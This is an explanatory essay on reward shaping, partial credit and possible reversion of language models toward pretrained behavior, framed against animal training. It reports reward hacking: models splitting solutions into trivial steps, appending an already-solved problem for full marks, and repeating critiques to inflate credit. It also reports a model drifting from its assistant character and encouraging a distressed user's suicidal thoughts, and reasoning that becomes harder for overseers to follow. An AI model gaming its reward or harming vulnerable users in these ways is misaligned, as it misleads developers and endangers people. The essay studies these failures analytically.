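In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) drew on behavioral psychology to train a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. They gave it extra reward for making progress toward the goal. The learner rode in a loop and collected that reward over and over.

Suppose the rider earns one point for each meter it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A loop that goes ten meters closer and ten meters back earns ten points a lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 meters away earns 1,000 points once, so a rider that circles more than 100 times earns more. Unless the reward for arriving is very large, circling is the best policy under this reward function.

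Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid the problem. Let s be the learner's situation, or state, before an action and s′ its state afterward. The bonus for the action is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as one that gives higher numbers to states closer to the goal. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

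Now add up the bonuses over a whole episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T:

1. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
2. The second comes one step later, so it counts γ times as much, which makes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
3. The −γΦ(s₁) in the second bonus cancels the γΦ(s₁) in the first, and the same thing happens at every later step.
4. Only two terms are left, γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of the final state is zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The learner can't change its starting state, so the bonuses shift every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, which gives the same result. With γ equal to 1, the circling bicycle now earns ten points on the way in and loses ten on the way out.

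Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer can assume more about the task. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly a learner will find it. In a maze, a learner may have to move away from the goal to reach it, so distance to the goal, though an obvious choice of potential, can be a poor guide. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, makes a similar point about rewards based on straight-line distance.

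Many learners store an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its estimates. This kind of reward shaping is therefore more like starting with an animal already inclined to do the right thing than like feeding an animal for approximations.

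Language models often receive one score for a whole rollout. If that score includes a potential-based bonus, every rollout on the same prompt gains the same −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group's average score cancels this term, so failed rollouts that tied without the bonus still tie with it. To separate them, engineers have to let a failed rollout keep some credit for how far it got, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

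### Telling failures apart

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, took that option with a model that handles customer service calls by voice. During a call the model can look up and change records in a database, and each lookup or change is a tool call. The model succeeds only if it meets every condition of the task, including leaving the database in the correct final state, so one misheard digit in an order number can make the call fail. The untrained model got a detail of this kind wrong in 32% of spoken calls, compared with 2% when it received the same tasks as text.

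In one experiment, researchers sampled four rollouts for each task. Under an all-or-nothing score, 84% of the groups had four identical results and so produced no update. The researchers then added 0.1 to the score for each tool call that worked and subtracted 0.1 for each that failed. Four failures that had all scored 0 might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.125, so the update makes the first and third rollouts more probable, even though they failed, and the other two less probable. With this change, 99.6% of groups produced an update.

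The group average also changes during training. A rollout that scores 0.20 is above average in this example, but if the model improves until the average is 0.40, training makes the same rollout less probable. The criterion rises even though the reward function is fixed, much as it does in a percentile schedule, which compares an animal's responses with its own recent ones. Reward shaping with a group baseline is therefore closer to what a dog trainer does than it appears from the reward function alone.

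After training, the model completed 53% of tasks, up from 24%, on a separate test with different simulated callers, telephone-quality sound and its own scoring program. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus is not potential-based, so a model could in principle earn credit by making pointless tool calls. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the trained model took slightly fewer turns per call (24 instead of 26) and made unauthorized changes to the database in 10% of tasks instead of 23%. But the 24% completion rate is for the model before this training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the partial credit rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

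### Credit for a nearly correct sentence

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward more directly. They trained models to produce one exact sentence, the *Forrest Gump* line about life and a box of chocolates. Each model came in three versions. One was unmodified, one had supervised training that made the sentence more common, and one had training in the opposite direction, which suppressed the sentence to nearly 0%.

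The sparse reward gave credit only for an answer that contained the exact sentence, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two. The target has 68 characters, so a version with one wrong letter scores 67/68, or about 0.985. The table shows how often each unmodified model produced the exact sentence over 10,000 samples.

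| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After credit for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Size evidently mattered less than the starting rate, since only the largest model learned nothing. Even the model that started at 3.52% made no visible progress for about 40 training steps before it improved quickly. The versions with the extra supervised training started between 8% and 43%, and all rose above 92% with sparse reward, while the suppressed versions stayed at 0%.

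Clay and colleagues write that the model that began at about 0.5% accuracy "failed entirely" under sparse reward, but their table shows it reaching 10.0%. It was still usually wrong, but its accuracy had improved roughly twentyfold. With this result included, the effect of sparse reward looks more like a gradual change than the sharp threshold they describe, below which it does nothing.

Dense reward, which gives credit for closeness, did not always work better than sparse reward. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with extra supervised training produced the exact sentence less often with dense reward. Clay and colleagues suggest that the dense reward gave too little incentive to prefer the exact sentence to a close approximation. A model that already scores 0.985 for an approximation can gain only 0.015 more by producing the exact sentence.

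Clay and colleagues conclude that accurate partial credit can teach a model behavior it almost never produced before. Their sentence experiment supports a narrower claim, because every model that improved with credit for closeness had already produced the exact sentence at least 0.3% of the time, and every model that started at 0% stayed there. They say the 8B model failed because it never produced the sentence, but credit for closeness is supposed to work even when the model never does. Perhaps the model's answers were all about equally far from the target, so none earned noticeably more credit than the others, much as a trainer would have no closer attempts to reward if a dog sat completely still.

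### Credit for each step of a problem

Clay and colleagues also used a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y, each from −100 to 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so a pair is a solution if either factor is zero. The first factor gives 51 pairs and the second gives 67, for a total of 118. But this counts (0, 0) twice, so the answer is 117.

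A second language model graded each attempt, giving credit for five steps: setting up a method such as factoring, finding how x and y are related, applying the limits, counting the pairs for one factor, and subtracting the pair that was counted twice. The credits were 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.60. They increase because Clay and colleagues foresaw that, with equal credits, a model might complete three steps and stop, since going on would risk its reward for little gain. The correct answer earned 1.0 whatever the steps, and the near miss, 118, earned 0.6. An attempt that kept repeating steps without reaching the answer lost 0.3, because models often repeat early steps that earn credit.

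They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, 128 attempts at the problem before and after training.

| Version of the model | Before training | Sparse reward | Credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Extra supervised training on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model went from 5 correct attempts out of 128 to 118, and some of its solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution used in the supervised training. But the researchers wrote the step credits for this one problem, knowing the answer and the most likely mistake, and tested the model on the same problem. The experiment shows that a good enough description of the intermediate steps can get a model to a solution it otherwise rarely finds. Writing such descriptions for thousands of problems would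 take much more work, and the experiment doesn't show that a model trained this way gets better at problems it hasn't seen.

The credit also has to depend on progress. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues gave models random scores that had nothing to do with their answers. A model produces its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most random reward. A Qwen model that was already strong at math improved when they trained it this way on 100 math prompts, which replicated an earlier result that had surprised researchers. The same training lowered OLMo 3's score on grade-school math problems from 86% to about 32%, but its scores on general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three percentage points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three of OLMo's scores collapsed. This is a little like Skinner's account of superstition, in which food strengthens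 whatever behavior it happens to follow.

### Partial progress over long tasks

Sparse reward quickly becomes less effective as tasks get longer. If a model reaches each of 24 intermediate results 80% of the time, it reaches all of them in about one attempt in 200. Fu, Frans and colleagues therefore reward a model for the intermediate results it reaches (*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, 2026).

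Their method needs one worked solution for each problem. They list the solution's main results, ending with the answer, and count how many of these a rollout has reached by the end of each segment. Each segment's reward is the increase in that count. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every result, so a model can take a different route from the worked solution without losing credit.

They tested the method with a small Qwen model on artificial word problems of adjustable length. A Gemini model judged which results a rollout had reached when the method required it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after the same amount of training.

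| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Each logically consistent segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Results reached, one score per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Results reached, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, the segment scores did slightly worse than rewarding the final answer alone, and another method that used the worked solutions did best, at 82.8%. The segment scores had an advantage only as the problems got longer. Rewarding segments for being logically consistent did badly at every length, probably because a statement can be true without helping to reach the answer. A dog trainer would have a similar problem if they clicked for any tidy movement, whether or not it brought the dog nearer the cupboard.

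Fu and colleagues prove that the same policies are best under their reward and under the final-answer reward. The rewards in a rollout add up to the number of results reached, and a rollout can get the maximum only by reaching the answer, so no policy can beat one that always reaches the answer. The proof assumes that such a policy exists. If none does, the best policy can differ between the two rewards, because their method, unlike a potential-based bonus, lets a failed rollout keep its credit.

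Suppose a problem is graded on ten results, worth one point each, and a model can tackle it in two ways. A cautious approach always reaches five results but never the answer. A risky approach has a 30% chance of reaching the answer and earning all ten points, and otherwise earns nothing. The cautious approach averages five points and the risky one three, so partial credit favors the approach that never solves the problem.

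Fu and colleagues found a related complication with real math problems. They trained a model on problems it had failed in all 16 attempts, limiting rollouts to 4,000 tokens in one version and 8,000 in another. The 4,000-token version had no chance of finishing, so all its reward came from intermediate results. It still did better when both versions could later write up to 16,000 tokens. The 8,000-token version had learned to guess early and stop, and they suspect that pressure to finish within the limit caused this. On a broader set of math problems, the gains from partial credit were small and uneven. The model trained with partial credit solved 53.5% of the problems from one 2025 contest, compared with 56.0% for a model rewarded only for final answers, but it did better on another contest (37.9% against 35.4%).

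### Settling for the approximation

The suppressed model in Clay and colleagues' math experiment seems to have settled for partial credit. When it received credit for intermediate steps, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. No wrong answer could earn more than 0.6, so nearly all its attempts must have earned that maximum. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had relearned the intermediate steps. It may also have learned to answer 118, which earned 0.6 on its own.

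A learner can also earn partial credit in ways the designer didn't intend. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting to the ball, so it keeps touching the ball and never tries to score.

Language models do similar things with step rewards. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The models learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one earns 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30, for its steps. If the model writes the correct part as 19 trivial steps, the same mistake is one step in 20 and the steps earn 0.38. Under another reward, which had no penalty for the number of steps, models wrote everything as a single step. When the reward model judged the whole response without checking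 its format, some models attempted the problem, then added a different, already solved problem and got full marks.

The obvious fix is to change the reward, but the model may then find another way to exploit it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned credit for writing critiques that matched human ones. At first it wrote far too many, since extra critiques could only add matches. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized unmatched critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating the same critique, and its credit for matching rose while its reward for reaching the right judgment fell. The researchers then had to tell the grader to check for repetition first.

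Engineers can miss this if they watch only the training reward. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the training score was about 0.50 while the model's accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The quality of the grader affects how far this goes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders that scored answers against a list of criteria. The weaker grader agreed with a panel of reference graders 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

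A dog can also exploit partial credit. If a trainer clicks each time the dog turns toward the cupboard, it can turn away and back again for another click, much as the bicycle earned reward by circling. The trainer would normally notice this within a minute and start clicking only for steps toward the cupboard, whereas a reward function keeps rewarding the same behavior until someone changes it.

A trainer whose animal is stuck at an intermediate stage can stop rewarding that stage and select from the more varied behavior that follows. But if all of a model's rollouts earn 0.6 and the engineers cut that credit to zero, the rollouts all still score the same, so training against the group average changes nothing. The engineers have to get variation from another source, such as worked examples or a different prompt.

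## Whether pretrained models drift back as animals do

The Brelands' pigs went back to something pigs do without training. In a language model, the older behavior would have to come from pretraining, which gives the model a large repertoire before it receives any reward.

### Whether pretraining resembles instinct

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he pointed to the newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. Evolution must have built in this ability, because no reward could have taught it so quickly. Engineers don't know how to run evolution, he said, but they can train a model to imitate text from the internet, which also gives it a lot of knowledge and skill before reinforcement learning starts.

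The comparison explains well where the first response comes from, because neither an untrained rat's lever presses nor a pretrained model's occasional successes come from reward.

Karpathy doubts that the comparison goes much further. He said that engineers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because models come from imitating people's writing and brains come from a very different process. He was referring to a post on his blog, which Simon Willison identifies as *Animals vs Ghosts*. Patel objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy accepted much of this but thought that pretraining supplies both. He also had the impression that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly on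 problems unlike anything on the internet. If so, that reliance may be the closest thing a model has to an instinct that interferes with a trained task.

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, rejects even the idea that imitation gives a model a useful starting point. In Patel's other 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that a model can get some answers right by imitating people and then improve through experience. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that a model which only predicts what a person would write has no goal, so it has no right answer to guess at. He added that animals learn by prediction and trial and error, without being shown examples of what to do.

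Qu's experiments support Patel on the practical question, since reward improved the two Qwen models only after they had trained on worked examples. Sutton's claim about animals is too strong, as the beluga that copied another whale shows. But he was right that a model's starting behavior lacks the kind of purpose an animal's has. A pig roots because it is looking for food, whereas a pretrained model has no hunger and no feeding system that a wooden coin could set off.

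Another proposal is that training a model is more like selective breeding than like evolution. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, and engineers choose the text and the rewards. The comparison is loose in one respect, because breeders must wait for a useful variant to be born, while a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters directly. But it suggests that returning to older behavior need not be harmful. Breeders gave dogs many of their innate tendencies on purpose, so a dog that falls back on them may still do what its owner wants. Pretraining falls between breeding and evolution, since engineers choose the text in bulk and much of it shows behavior they don't want.

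Evolution and breeding shape an animal's genes, and teaching a pig to carry coins doesn't change them. Reinforcement learning changes the same parameters that pretraining set, so it can edit the model's original behavior as well as add to it. Clay and colleagues, for example, used further training to almost completely suppress a sentence that their models had sometimes produced. Pretrained behavior can therefore come back only if later training has left it partly in place.

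### What would count as drift

The definition that the Brelands gave for animals carries over to models fairly directly. Engineers would have to see all of the following:

1. The model learns a behavior and reliably earns reward for it.
2. Training continues on the same tasks with the same reward.
3. Behavior that the pretrained model showed before any reward becomes more common again.
4. The model earns less reward as a result.

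A change in a model's behavior counts as instinctive drift only if the rule for earning reward stays the same, because an animal also goes back to its old behavior when its food stops, which is extinction. The reward the model earns also has to fall. If its training score holds up while its accuracy on other questions declines, it has probably found another way to earn the score.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that models drift. The policy gradient pushes average reward up, and nothing in it corresponds to the innate bias that makes Dayan and colleagues' simulated pigeon lose food. Individual updates are noisy, so reward can fall for a while, but there is no obvious reason for the noise to return the model to what it did before training.

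A model that trains on many tasks at once could still appear to drift to someone who watched only one of them. The tasks share the same parameters, so an update that helps with nine of them may hurt the tenth. Average reward would then rise while performance on the tenth task went back toward its starting level.

### Reversion after further training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models can lose trained behavior quickly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. A separate program measured how often each model completed the opening words of a review positively. Models that had seen more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. Scores fell steeply at first and then leveled off. The same happened with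 models trained to give safe answers and then trained on unsafe ones.

Ji and colleagues call the rapid fall "rebound". They argue that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior, and that the fall slowed because the models had nearly reached it. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as one would expect if pretraining caused it.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, so they measured how well a model fits a body of text by how much it could compress it. Under their assumptions, when new training disturbs the model, its fit to each body of text worsens in inverse proportion to its size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the set of examples that taught the model to be safe, the same disturbance damages the fit to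 the safety examples about 1,000 times as much. The proof treats the model as if it had learned everything together, although in practice the safety examples come after pretraining.

This isn't drift, because the training target changed. A model that writes negative reviews after training on them may simply have learned to write them. The result that the best-trained models ended up worst is harder to explain this way, since a model that merely started higher should end up level with the others. Still, the equivalent for the pigs would be a trainer who stopped rewarding them for carrying coins and started rewarding them for rooting. The models also learned from examples rather than rewards throughout, so they had no reward to lose.

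*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on Ji and colleagues' account and links reversion mainly to new examples that differ sharply from the trained model's predictions. If that is right, the content of the new training largely determines how far a model reverts, whereas the pigs went back to rooting with no change in their training.

### Answers pulled toward probable text

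People have backaches and crave fatty food partly because human bodies adapted to conditions that have since changed. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked whether language models have similar quirks, since they learn to predict text but people use them for other tasks. The researchers predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is a common string of words, even on tasks where that should make no difference.

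One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding only requires counting back, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

Suppose a message decodes to "she poured the tea into the cap". The coded letters might favor "cap" over "cup" by 100 to 1. But if "cup" is 1,000 times more common than "cap" at that point in ordinary text, a model that weighs both kinds of evidence will favor "cup" by 10 to 1 and get the answer wrong.

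Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily remove this effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which often did better than earlier models. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to be more accurate on probable answers when it reversed lists of words, decoded Pig Latin, and swapped certain words with the ones before them, and to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. GPT-4 and o1 are now old, so these figures don't reliably indicate the size of the effect in current models.

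These results come closer than Ji and colleagues' to showing an older tendency that makes a model give wrong answers. But each test measured a model at one point in time, whereas the pigs carried coins well for weeks before they began to root them. The cipher results give no evidence that a model first learned to write "cap" and then went back to "cup" as training continued.

### Leaving the trained character

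A pretrained model can write in almost any voice, and developers then train it to speak as one character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how firmly three models keep to that character. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The roles differed mostly along one line, with fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' ordinary assistant behavior was very close to the consultant end.

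The researchers then tracked a model's position on this line during long conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept it near the assistant end, but it moved away when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings or were emotionally vulnerable. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved further away as it went on, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within their normal range made harmful responses less common.

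Some of what the models moved toward may predate the assistant character. The researchers had access to the pretrained version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and its roles differed along nearly the same lines as in the trained version. They concluded that later training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. This is the closest parallel to instinct in these studies, because a wide range of older behavior seems to remain available beneath the trained behavior.

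However, the model isn't trained during these conversations. Its parameters stay fixed, so it begins the next conversation as the same assistant, whereas the pigs got worse from week to week. A conversation about suffering or consciousness may act more like the light that comes on when a rat's lever presses will be rewarded, by bringing out behavior the model could already produce.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B changed significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also describes an argument that a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. If the training meant here is assistant training, the model is moving toward rewarded behavior, whereas the pigs moved away from it.

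| Evidence | Learned a rewarded behavior | Same reward continued | Older behavior returned | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Brelands' pigs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversion after further training | Learned from examples | No | Probably | No reward to lose |
| Answers pulled toward probable text | Partly | No further training | Never fully went away | Yes, if answers are scored |
| Leaving the assistant character | Yes | No further training | Partly | No reward during conversations |

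### Reasoning text that moves away from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning can also move a model away from the kind of text it learned in pretraining. When engineers score only the final answer, the model's earlier reasoning can take any form that leads to a correct answer.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, changes the way models write. Language drift is their term for writing that becomes nonstandard or hard to follow. It can matter for safety because developers read models' reasoning to check what the models are doing. Language drift is nearly the reverse of instinctive drift.

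Sullivan and Koller measured language drift as the KL divergence between human writing and the model's writing, a number that grows as two sets of probabilities move apart. They proved that a model can drift without limit while its reward for correct answers never falls, because that reward doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning. Supervised training limits drift because it keeps the model close to a fixed set of examples. The first proof shows that reward permits drift but, as Sullivan and Koller point out, not that reward causes it.

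They also proved that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can earn. This sounds worse than it is, because their measure counts more than strange wording. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes just as they do but makes fewer mistakes. If the model is right with probability p, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/p) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − p)).

This divergence is about 0.37 when the model is right 99.9% of the time and 1.06 when it is right 99.9999% of the time, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. So a model can "drift" by this measure while writing clear English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that if a model kept writing people's mistaken reasoning on hard problems but reached correct answers, it would have changed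 what the words mean.

Some evidence suggests that restricting a model's wording worsens its performance in practice. Sullivan and Koller cite a report that when DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers penalized it for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, the model became easier to read but performed worse.

Sullivan and Koller ran their own experiment with three small pretrained models and grade-school math problems. They trained some copies on human solutions with supervised learning, and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They then cut each model's reasoning off at ten different points and asked three other models to guess its final answer from that part, without seeing the problem. More accurate guesses meant the reasoning was easier to follow. In the table, a negative number means that the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than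 after supervised training.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in how easily others followed the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer the model gave was right. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller argue that reward makes a model's language drift when the model has to find new behavior, as Llama and Gemma did, but not when the model can build on what it already does.

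With only three models, something else about Qwen could explain the difference. The comparison is also weak evidence about the direction of drift, because the supervised copies learned from human-written solutions, which may have made their reasoning easier to follow than it was before that training. The gap between the two kinds of training therefore doesn't show how far reinforcement learning moved a model from its starting point.

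Sullivan and Koller also tested whether models could follow the reasoning of other copies trained the same way. Llama and Gemma copies trained with reward followed each other's reasoning less well than copies trained on human solutions did. Each copy seems to have developed its own habits, whereas the Brelands saw the same rooting in pig after pig. This would make sense, since the pigs inherited a shared way of looking for food and nothing pushed the models' wording in a common direction.

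### The penalty for departing from the starting model

Engineers often guard against changes like these by adding a penalty to the reward. Clay and colleagues give the quantity that a model then learns to maximize as the average of

r/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward for an answer, π is the model's policy, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model's policy just before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence now measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and c sets the weight of the reward relative to that distance. The penalty keeps the model's language fluent and makes it harder for the model to earn reward in unintended ways.

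The policy that maximizes this quantity gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/c). Suppose the reference model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives this policy's success rate for several values of c.

| c | Factor for correct answers, e^(1/c) | Success rate at the optimum |
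|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 43% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99% |

If the reference never produces the correct answer, no value of c helps, because any number multiplied by zero is still zero.

The penalty can produce something that looks just like drift. Suppose engineers train the model with c at 0.1 until it succeeds 99% of the time, then continue with c at 0.2. Its success rate will fall toward 43%, and its old wrong answers will return. But the quantity the model is learning to maximize rises from about −0.24 to 0.55 as this happens, because the smaller penalty more than makes up for the lost reward. Similarly, a trainer could feed a pig for carrying coins but give it less food for behaving unlike an ordinary pig. If the pig went back to rooting, it would be following the trainer's rule, but the Brelands imposed no such rule on their pigs.

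The reference model has usually had supervised training already, so the penalty pulls the model being trained toward the behavior learned in that stage, not all the way back to pretrained behavior.

This penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction from Sullivan and Koller's measure, so it penalizes improvement less. If a model that is right 90% of the time stops making mistakes but otherwise writes the same way, the penalty is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1. Engineers may therefore be able to discourage strange wording without penalizing improvement much when the starting model already does fairly well. The penalty is much larger when the starting model rarely succeeds. For a model that is right 0.5% of the time, it is ln(200), or about 5.3.

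### Whether repeated changes wear trained behavior away

Developers often train a model again after its main training, to add a skill or fix a fault. Each round might undo some of what the model learned before, so that it behaves more like the pretrained model. Ji and colleagues report results that lend this some support, and cite work in which training on harmless data also weakened models' safety behavior. This would still not be instinctive drift, because the new training would cause the change.

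One reply to this worry is that a model that reverted to its pretrained behavior would be incoherent and would not pursue goals of its own. For example, after answering a math problem, Sullivan and Koller's pretrained models invented new problems and answered those too, until they reached the length limit. These models were continuing a pattern in the text, whereas a rooting pig is carrying out an organized search for food. A model that had reverted this far would be useless for most purposes, and its developers would probably notice quickly.

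The reply is less reassuring if a model reverts only partly. The Llama model that encouraged suicidal thoughts could still hold a conversation, and it didn't need a goal of its own to do harm. A model that had lost only part of its assistant training could seem normal on routine tasks such as coding, which kept models in the assistant role.

### An experiment that would show drift

The cipher task would make a good test because researchers can predict which mistakes pretraining should produce. They would collect messages whose correct decoding is improbable, such as the one about pouring tea into a cap, and write down the probable wrong answer for each. Before rewarding the model, they would measure how often it gives the right answer, the predicted wrong one, and anything else. If it almost never succeeds, a few worked examples could help it produce some correct answers.

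They would then reward only correct decoding, with no penalty for departing from the starting model, until about 95% of answers were right. Training would continue for many times longer with the same kind of message and the same reward. At 95% accuracy, about a third of groups of eight rollouts still contain a failure, so the model would keep changing.

Drift would appear as a falling success rate, with "cup" replacing "cap" more and more often. With 400 new messages at each check, chance alone would typically move a success rate of 95% by about one percentage point, so a fall to 85% would clearly be more than chance. The researchers would need several runs to see whether the models go back to the same mistakes, as the pigs went back to rooting.

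A second set of copies should decode messages whose correct answers are probable sentences. If their success also fell, the training itself would probably be unstable. If only the first set got worse, and mostly by making the predicted mistakes, pretraining would be the likely cause. Researchers could check this further by repeating the experiment on versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining, as Ji and colleagues did, since drift should be stronger in versions with more pretraining. If no set got worse, that would count against drift on this task, although the pigs took weeks or months to change and nobody knows how many training updates that equals.
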